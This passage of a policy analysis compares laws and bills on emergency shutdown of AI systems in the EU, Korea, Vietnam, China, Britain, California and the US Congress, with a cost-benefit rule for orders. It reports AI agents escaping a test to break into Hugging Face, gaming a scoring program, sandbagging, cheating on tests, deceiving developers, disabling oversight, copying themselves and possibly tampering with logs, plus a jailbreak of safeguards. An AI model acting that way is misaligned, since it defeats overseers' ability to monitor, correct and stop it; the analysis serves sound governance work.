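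Section 8 also assumes that the company can carry out the order. It does not require Harrow to build controls in advance or set a procedure for checking that every copy has stopped. An auditor with access to Harrow's records might notice a copy still running on a research machine, but smaller developers may have no such auditor. H.R. 9917 addresses both problems with a duty to prepare and inspections. The best emergency law would probably combine these with the FRONTIER Act's authority over training and rules for ending an order.

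Approval before release would do the most to prevent harm from an open-weight model, because the government could refuse before anyone downloaded it. But safe models would have to wait too, and a slow or hostile regulator could hold back a company without declaring an emergency. Approval would also come too late to prevent an accident during internal testing. The SAFE AI Act would address this by requiring tests before companies use models internally, but this would give the government a much larger continuing role inside the companies, and the government would need enough skilled evaluators to avoid causing delays.

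## What shutdown powers exist or are proposed in US states and other countries?

None of the federal bills has passed, but several governments outside Washington can already order a company to stop an AI system or service. Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies and found a binding requirement about stopping an AI system in only seven.

Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. This excluded older laws that also cover it, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a kind of output, such as deepfakes. Perez counted an instrument among the seven if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system to have a built-in way to halt. Perez did not count measures that only cut off a single misbehaving user.

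The ratio somewhat understates how common shutdown powers are in law. Thirteen of the forty entries are US state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem in similar ways. Counting them as one entry would make the ratio seven out of 28. The list also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which were not expected to be binding. On the other hand, the list leaves out many countries because they have no AI statute. As of July 2026, these included Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it contains no power to halt anything.

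| Law | Who can or must act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The companies that supply and use a system; national authorities; the European Commission | Mostly on finding a risk or a breach | High-risk systems, or the supply of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
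| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a breach | Whatever breaks the Act |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | After a serious incident | The system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The content, or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The service |
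| California AI Transparency Act | The provider and its licensee | The licensee disables the labelling of AI content | That licensee's use |

### The EU's stop button and its recall power

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The overseer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

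Suppose a power company near Frankfurt controls part of its grid with a product built on Tern, Harrow's fictional model. Under the Act, one of the company's engineers must be able to stop that product. Tern would keep running for everyone else, because the duty applies to the high-risk system and not to the underlying model. The Act does not define a safe state, a serious omission for a power grid, where an abrupt halt could do more damage than a slow handover. It also gives no public official the power to use the stop function.

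Article 26 requires deployers to suspend their use of a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed. But the provider writes the instructions, and deployers usually cannot inspect the model, so they may learn of a danger only after something has gone wrong.

National authorities can also act, but on deadlines better suited to a faulty hiring tool than to a cyberattack in progress. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can restrict or recall it themselves if the company fails to act. They can also demand action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. Companies have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, or ten if someone has died.

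Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as a measure "aiming" to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. Perez points out that only the definition of recall extends the authorities' powers to a system already in operation. The word "aiming" suggests that an attempt could count as a recall even if some copies kept running.

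Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It is the only binding provision in the survey that applies directly to such models, and a company that refuses the request can be fined. Harrow could comply easily while Tern was a hosted model. If it had published the weights, its duty would be less clear, partly because Article 93 refers to recalling a *model*, while Article 3 defines recall for an AI *system*. The Commission might be satisfied if Harrow took down the download page and asked known users to stop using the model, or it might expect more.

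Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are.

Articles 14 and 93 were both due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under those dates, no company would have to supply the Article 14 stop button yet. The proposal did not postpone Article 93, but by early December 2026 that power had applied for only four months, so there was little or no evidence of how the Commission would use it.

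The Act can also move a duty away from the company best able to carry it out. If Harrow sold a grid-control system and a German firm put its own name on it, the German firm would normally become the provider, even if Harrow still ran the model. Harrow would have to give the German firm information and technical help, but mainly to help show that the system meets the rules. The Act has no rule for what Harrow must do when the German firm needs the system stopped.

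### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020, in a general law on digital services. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central administrative agency ask a developer, user or provider to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies." The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

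This is one of the few powers anywhere that an official could use against a running system before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that nobody has to prepare for it. The science minister may publish and recommend standards for shutdown controls, but cannot use this article to make companies install them. A company without the controls might even cite their absence as its good cause. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no agency in charge, would work in a real emergency.

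Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 22, 2026, did not fix this. It requires companies to manage risks and assign human oversight to high-impact AI. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act also provides for funding research into how the older law's emergency shutdown provision, written six years earlier, might work.

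Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on March 1, 2026, assigns responsibilities after a serious incident more clearly than any other national law in the survey. Developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix the system. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, even if the company is already responding.

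The Vietnamese authorities have a broader power over systems that were running before the law took effect. They can have such a system suspended or terminated if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power is part of a transitional rule that gives most older systems until March 2027 to comply, and those in healthcare, education and finance until September 2027. The arrangement is odd because a new and more capable system would be harder to stop in advance than an old one.

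China's rules grew out of its control of online information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by further training the model. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. They could therefore take a chatbot offline over political content more easily than they could stop an agent that had broken no content rule.

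The measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since July 15, 2026, come closer to a safety power. A provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct violations to stop its service. Investigators need the records to work out what happened, and no other law in the survey requires providers to keep them when a service is stopped. However, the measures cover only services that imitate human interaction, so they would not apply to a coding agent that doesn't.

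### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed regulations letting a Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system used or deployed by one (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the amendment with Sobel.

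The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covered large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

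Data-centre operators would have had to install equipment to obey an order, keep a secure channel to the minister and take part in regular emergency exercises. Neither of the July bills in Congress requires such exercises. The secure channel guards against an attacker impersonating an official and using the stop command to take a system offline, a danger Perez raises in general terms. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

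Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. The regulations could then have let the minister, or an appointee, close the premises or switch off the systems directly, whereas the US proposals rely on the company to operate the controls. The minister would also have had to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown direction within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

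If officials closed an operator's premises or systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The text attached this right to the enforcement powers and did not expressly extend it to the original shutdown direction. An operator that obeyed the direction immediately might therefore have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, with a less certain route to compensation than an operator that waited for officials to arrive.

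The amendment also might not have covered agents that escaped from a developer's internal test, which is how the Hugging Face attack began. It applied only to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services.

MPs debated the proposal on June 16, four days after the American order against Anthropic. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, citing that order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American technology. The bill reached the House of Lords without a shutdown power, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled another amendment there to create one.

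The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on September 11. Its spokesperson told reporters that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that switching off access at home would give little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

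Both are right that a British minister could not stop a model running in Oregon. But Sobel's amendment was aimed at an AI system that was already damaging important British systems from a data centre. If that data centre were in London, the minister could stop the attack from that site even if the same model was still running abroad. An attacker might move the work to another country, but the move would give defenders time to respond.

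On October 19 the government tabled its own narrower amendment, meant to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported in September that Sobel was also planning a separate AI Security Bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

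### California's two attempts

California legislators passed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required a developer to have the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model, according to the California Legislature's summary. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled.

The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a file on a stranger's computer once the developer no longer controlled it. Harrow would have had to be able to stop Tern in Oregon and Frankfurt but not on the thousand downloaders' machines. A company that published its weights could therefore meet the duty, but the downloaded copies would be left alone. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so its effect on open-weight developers is unclear.

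SB 1047 also placed a shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters in some circumstances, so the company renting out the chips, as well as the developer, could have stopped a model. Developers had to state in advance when they would shut a model down and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not let an official order a shutdown.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California State Assembly, he still agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a reporting law. SB 53 and a similar New York law cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but neither specifies what officials should do with a report of such a case.

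The only California law among Perez's seven covers the labelling of AI output. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The licensee must then stop using the system, and government lawyers can sue to make it comply. Other customers can keep using the same model.

The agent attacks of 2026 changed Newsom's position. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18.

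A California proposal would let state officials halt a model immediately on evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

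CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backstop for when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

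Unlike either of the July bills in Congress, the proposal has both a duty to prepare controls and rules for lifting an order. Its trigger still needs to be more specific. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" is a standard of judgement, with no stated evidence that would meet it. California could easily serve an order on the people who operate the controls, because many leading developers have their headquarters there, but a company would probably dispute whether one state could make it cut off customers in Texas or France.

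The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will begin working with them on the proposals in January.

### What even the binding laws leave out

Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, chips or electricity supply, and none provides for halting an agent at several places at once. Sobel's amendment and SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would each have filled part of this gap.

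The laws mostly specify whom companies must notify, but not who should act first or who should check that the system has stopped. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that finds a dangerous fault must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authority, but it has no power over whether another hospital keeps using the same system.

None of the forty is directed at sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. China's 2026 measures require app stores to refuse or remove offending apps, but removing an app does not remove a weights file hosted elsewhere.

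The company frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also contain little about stopping a model already in use. They mainly cover when to delay development or release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI moved the model into isolated test environments and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing Astra.

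## What evidence should justify an order, and who should review it?

OpenAI restricted Astra in August because it could not rule out a danger, although the model had not harmed anyone. Officials with a shutdown power would often have to act on similar evidence against a product that other people depend on. Having the authority does not settle whether to use it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal basis of the June order against Anthropic plausible but the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the wider complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it.

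### Waiting for harm, or acting on a forecast

An official who waits until a model has caused harm can point to facts that a judge can check. Perez finds that existing legal institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible. They do much worse with small harms that someone must stop before they add up, and with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

Suppose agents running on Tern, Harrow's fictional model, attack a payment network and do $10 billion of damage at a steady rate over ten hours. After nine hours the evidence is excellent, but an order that takes effect then prevents at most $1 billion of the damage.

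Acting on a forecast could prevent nearly all of the harm, but forecasts are often wrong. If a disaster follows a certain kind of warning sign 2 percent of the time, an official who acts on every such sign will stop 49 harmless models for every dangerous one. Almost every order will look like a mistake afterwards, even if the policy prevents more harm than it causes.

H.R. 9917 falls between these approaches because it requires a past incident but usually not past harm. The FRONTIER Act relies on the forecast itself.

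### A rule for comparing harm and cost

A simple rule can help with forecasts. Let *p* be the chance that the model causes a certain harm if it keeps running, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. Officials should order a stop when

*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that Tern will cause $10 billion of damage, an expected harm of $200 million, and that stopping it would cost $150 million. If a stop would prevent 90 percent of the expected harm, the order saves $180 million on average and is worth giving. If copies of Tern run elsewhere and a stop would prevent only half, it saves $100 million, less than it costs. The order breaks even when *r*, the share of harm prevented, is 0.75. If *r* is 0.5, the chance of the damage would have to exceed 3 percent to justify an order.

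The rule can also justify 49 false alarms, because 50 stops at *r* = 0.9 would cost $7.5 billion and on average prevent $9 billion of damage.

Much of the June dispute was about *r*. Anthropic argued that the danger went no further than what other public models could already do. If so, *r* was close to zero, and no estimate of *p* or *H* could have justified the order. But *r* was much higher if the bypass could unlock abilities that only Mythos had.

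Nobody can measure *p* precisely for a new model. Suppose Harrow's critics and defenders give estimates of 0.2, 2 and 20 percent, and officials find all three equally believable. The average is 7.4 percent, well above the middle estimate, and at *r* = 0.9 a stop would prevent $666 million of expected harm. Doubt about the danger can therefore strengthen the case for stopping. It also makes the rule easy to abuse, because an official who wants a shutdown only has to find one adviser who gives a very high estimate.

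### What the rule leaves out

The rule tests one measure at a time, so it can approve a shutdown when a milder measure would be better. Suppose throttling Tern costs $20 million and prevents 60 percent of the expected harm. The net gain is $100 million, compared with $30 million for a full shutdown at *r* = 0.9. Moving from throttling to shutdown would cost another $130 million but prevent only another $60 million of harm.

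It also treats the decision as final, though officials could stop Tern briefly while they learn more. Suppose the $150 million is the cost of 15 days without Tern, at $10 million a day. Suppose also that the 2 percent comes from a one-in-five chance that Tern has a serious fault, which would carry a 10 percent chance of disaster spread evenly over those days. If testers can find out within two days whether the fault exists, officials can stop Tern for two days and continue only if it does. At *r* = 0.9, this plan is worth about $134 million on average, against $30 million for stopping Tern for the full 15 days regardless. The plan is worth more because, four times out of five, it avoids 13 days of needless shutdown. This favours short orders combined with testing. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is closer to that than an order with no end date, though 45 days is still a long time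 if the tests take two.

A shutdown can create danger as well as reduce it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the June suspension hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to help. A security team that loses its best tool may leave flaws open for longer. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same frontier models, so a shutdown would hit many of them at once.

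The rule adds up dollars regardless of who pays them. Harrow and its customers bear most of *C*, while the benefit goes to everyone. The rule also requires putting a dollar value on lives. For a harm as large as human extinction, almost any *p* above zero would justify almost any order. Some people accept that conclusion, but anyone who rejects it needs a minimum standard of evidence as well as a calculation.

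Neither July bill contains the whole rule. Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the trigger for an order depends on the risk and size of a harm, but not on how much of that harm the order would prevent or what losses it would cause. This is odd, because the U.S. House text elsewhere requires auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. H.R. 9917 requires a response proportionate to the incident, which leaves room to consider the losses an order would cause, but it doesn't require the response to be proportionate to what customers would lose.

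### Three cases

The two bills give different answers on the June directive, the July attack on Hugging Face, and a model that hides an ability.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 text | FRONTIER Act, July 22 text |
|---|---|---|
| People bypass Fable's safeguards | No, because no covered incident had occurred | Possibly, if the bypass gave dangerous help that was not publicly available |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Unclear, because the attack began in a test | Unclear, because Commerce would have to forecast a much larger harm |
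| A model hides an ability | Yes in ordinary use, but probably not during a test | Only if there is also an imminent catastrophic risk |

H.R. 9917 lists a change to a model's "safety restrictions" as a sign of lost control, but only if the technology itself makes the change. In the Fable case in June, people got around the restrictions, so the jailbreak would not meet that test even if it counted as a change.

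The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because H.R. 9917 excludes occurrences inside structured testing, and the episode can be split into several occurrences. The agents built their message board inside OpenAI's test, but Hugging Face never agreed to be part of a test. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the agents also used exposed logins to enter at least four online services, whose owners presumably hadn't agreed either. The break-in can therefore be read as happening outside the test, even though the test was still running. Fox News instead treats the exclusion as an important distinction between the bill's trigger and the OpenAI incident.

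Even if the attack counts as outside, officials would have to show that the agents pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it." OpenAI could say the same, since it had asked its agents to hack. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research helps the government, because it found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program scoring them. Evading that program might also count as subverting a "monitoring mechanism", but H.R. 9917 doesn't make clear whether that term covers software that grades a test.

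The bills also differ on timing. H.R. 9917 requires only that the incident has occurred, so the Secretary could act after the danger had passed. Section 8 requires a risk that is still present or impending, so OpenAI could have replied that ending the test had removed the risk.

In the third case, suppose Tern can help design a virus but deliberately answers badly when testers ask about it, which researchers call sandbagging. Perez cites experiments in which language models sandbagged, and a July report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

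H.R. 9917 treats hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism as an incident, but again only outside structured testing. People usually look for dangerous abilities in tests, so the exclusion could remove the most likely way to catch a model that hides one. If Tern hid any ability from a live monitor while serving customers, even a harmless one, the trigger would apply. The bill also does not define "concealment." A model may fail a task because it is hiding an ability or because its training went badly, and the two can look identical from outside.

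This exclusion is in tension with one argument for the bill. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports the bill partly because advanced models "in controlled testing" tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers, but none of those events would be a covered incident.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are better worded. Developers must report deception that materially increases catastrophic risk unless it happened in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior." This would cover cheating on an ordinary virus test but exempt deception that a developer set out to provoke. H.R. 9917 could use the same wording. Section 8 would still require officials to forecast a catastrophe, however, and a model that cheats on its tests makes the evidence for that forecast unreliable.

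### Who can know enough to decide?

Perez argues that the June dispute was mainly about whose knowledge should count, since the government and Anthropic disagreed about who should make the final judgment on Fable's safety.

The developer usually knows the most about the model because it has the logs and the weights and can repeat an experiment. But it also loses money when the model stops, and it can misunderstand its own systems, as OpenAI did in July.

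The victim of an attack may learn of it first without knowing whose model is responsible, as Hugging Face did. Victims can therefore provide useful warnings but are poorly placed to judge what to shut down. The FRONTIER Act would create an incident-reporting channel open to both developers and the public. H.R. 9917 has no such channel, though the Secretary could accept warnings from anyone.

Warnings from other companies need more care. Amazon, which warned about Fable, invests in Anthropic and sells its models. The R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability that surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim." Officials might still be right to act on a warning from a company with a stake in the outcome, but if there is time, they should first have someone else repeat the experiment.

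Agencies can combine such reports with secret intelligence, and they don't sell models, but their weakness is expertise. H.R. 9917 would give the decision and a subpoena power to Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency is expert in defending networks, while the government's model testers work in the Commerce Department. Section 8 would give the decision to Commerce but contains no subpoena power. The better design would give the decision to a department that has both the model testers and subpoena power, or at least require Homeland Security to get a written assessment from Commerce's testers whenever it could safely wait a few hours.

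Expert bodies also need a secure legal basis. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought in outside experts to investigate major hacks. The board had no subpoena power and no statute of its own. The department dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

Outside evaluators could supply some of what agencies lack. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the June order. Perez writes that in September Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

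The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have that kind of access at the largest companies. Their incentives lean towards warning. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The bill also protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over disasters. Some referrals will therefore be too cautious, which is tolerable as long as Commerce checks them before ordering a long shutdown. However, the developer chooses the auditor, which creates pressure not to warn.

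Perez proposes giving both supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, which seems more useful than choosing a single expert. The victim can raise the alarm, the developer can supply the logs, and evaluators can test the model before an official decides. The logs should be stored where the model cannot edit them, because an agent that resists being stopped may also tamper with them.

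### Is the law hasty, and would it lower standards?

The text of H.R. 9917 on Rep. Ted Lieu's website is from July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the dates don't support the concerns Reason reports that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The June suspension may well have influenced the bill, and its undefined terms show that a bill drafted in a month can still be careless. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI takes the opposite view from the critics, crediting the sponsors with acting "before a crisis forces the question."

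Thierer also worried about a "false baseline of safety". Guccione told ITPro that a kill switch would not address every risk but would establish an emergency baseline that developers must meet. Both can be right, because a minimum improves safety at companies that would otherwise do less but might discourage others from doing more. The first effect is probably larger, since no federal law now requires a working off switch. Homeland Security would also have to renew its rules every year, so the minimum could rise.

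As an example of over-regulation, Thierer cites commercial drones, where years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the market. The analogy fits a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act better than an emergency power, which leaves a model alone until officials have a reason to intervene. The remark that American law does not govern Chinese systems is a stronger objection, because under the rule a rival model abroad lowers *r* by giving an attacker an alternative.

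### Political misuse and free speech

Thierer, a libertarian, thinks the power is far more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency, and Reason notes that an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly over fears for free speech. The progressive Center for American Progress has a similar worry, citing President Trump's "history of corruption and retaliation against enemies." Because this distrust crosses political lines, it is probably not just a reaction to who holds office.

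A federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was likely unlawful retaliation for speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. That case concerned government contracts, but a company that had criticised the administration could make the same claim against a shutdown order.

The sponsors reply that a statute would give the government "clear authority and process", so it wouldn't have to apply an export rule beyond its purpose. This is a good answer only if the statute also prevents the government from using other powers to issue the same orders. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making section 8 the exclusive procedure for imminent catastrophic risks. H.R. 9917 does not, so an administration could still use the export rule alongside the new statute. Both bills leave the decision to a cabinet member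 whom the President can dismiss.

A developer or user might challenge an order on free-speech grounds, arguing that a model's answers are speech and that stopping them is censorship. American courts have not settled whether such answers are speech. Even if they are, judges are more tolerant of rules aimed at something other than the message, so an order aimed at hacking would be easier to defend than one aimed at political answers. A company might also claim that the government issued the order to retaliate for the company's criticism. That criticism is protected speech whether or not the model's answers are. The company would need evidence of the government's motive, which is another reason to require written findings.

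### Mistaken orders and who pays for them

Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards." The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its headline. That is hard to accept as a general claim, but a mistaken order against a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could hurt people.

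Neither bill would compensate anyone for such an order. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but a temporary restriction on using property is much harder to challenge than a seizure. Under *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court's usual test, judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A company that sued over 45 days of revenue lost to a safety order would probably fail. Its customers, who own no part of the model, would have an even weaker claim.

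Congress could still require the agency to compensate Harrow and its customers whenever a hearing found the evidence inadequate. The agency would then bear some of the cost *C* in the rule, but its officials might then hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from a general fund, and only when officials had ignored evidence available at the time, would reduce that problem. Paying for every false alarm would make little sense, since 49 out of 50 justified orders might be false alarms.

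### How soon should a judge look?

Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes something away, but emergencies are a long-standing exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, with a prompt chance to contest the order afterwards. Both July bills could rely on this ruling, but they are weaker on what happens after an order is issued.

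Under H.R. 9917, Harrow can go to the D.C. Circuit immediately, but an appeals court normally works from the agency's record, and the bill requires no written reasons. Section 8 provides a much fuller record but keeps ordinary claims out of court until there is a final order. At the earlier hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence", which the section does not define. In federal contracting, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The bill also asks for a "material" risk without giving a number, so it is unclear what officials must reasonably believe. After a final order, a judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and so might uphold an order based on a weak forecast if it is carefully explained.

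The exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not cover a company's claim that the Secretary issued a particular order to punish it for criticism. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but the company could spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the court can hear it.

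Supporters of limited review have a reasonable point: a judge who pauses an order in error could let a disaster happen, and few judges can assess a claim about virus design. Still, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown and when that would be justified. Congress could keep the order in force while a judge reviewed the evidence in private within, say, five days, with help from a technical expert whom neither side had chosen. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary had real evidence, had considered something milder than a shutdown, and was acting for the reason stated in the order, and would not need to decide whether Tern was safe.

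## Would the penalties make companies comply?

Even if a judge upholds an order against Tern, Harrow's own engineers would still have to switch the model off, and each day without it may cost Harrow millions of dollars. The July bills rely on fines, court orders and, in one case, prison to make companies obey. Some of the fines look small compared with the revenue of the largest AI companies, though revenue is a poor measure of what a company gains by refusing.

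### What a company could lose

The U.S. House text of H.R. 9917 sets two levels of fine. A company that breaks an ordinary duty, such as maintaining shutdown controls or reporting an incident on time, can be fined up to $2 million a day. The maximum for breaking the rules on emergency orders is $20 million a day. Those rules also require a company to preserve the weights and notify users, so Harrow could switch Tern off within minutes and still face the higher fine if it failed to do either.

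Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House text of July 22, allows fines of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. It doesn't specify how to count violations within a day. If Harrow kept Tern running both for customers and for its own researchers, the government might count two violations a day and seek $20 million for each day. A cloud company that knowingly helped would face its own fine.

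| Law or bill | Breach | Maximum for the company | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 text | Missing controls or a late report | $2 million a day | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 text | Breaking the rules on emergency orders | $20 million a day | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 22 text | Breaking the rules on outside audits | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 22 text | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Up to ten years, if wilful |
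| EU AI Act | Ignoring a Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The later federal proposals are less specific about the size of penalties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act will include civil penalties but gives no amounts. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability could matter more than a fine, because damages grow with the harm. If Tern wrecked a payment network, Harrow might owe billions of dollars. But the victims would have to prove their losses, and Harrow could not pay more than it owns.

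Other members of Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, with powers to break up companies and imprison executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would make executives certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal testing. A minimum prevents a friendly official from settling for a token fine, which the July bills would allow.

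### When does a fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey if the fine it expects is larger than what it gains by disobeying. Let *F* be the fine for one day, *q* the chance that the government proves the breach and collects, and *G* the company's gain from keeping the model on for that day. The fine deters when

*q* × *F* > *G*

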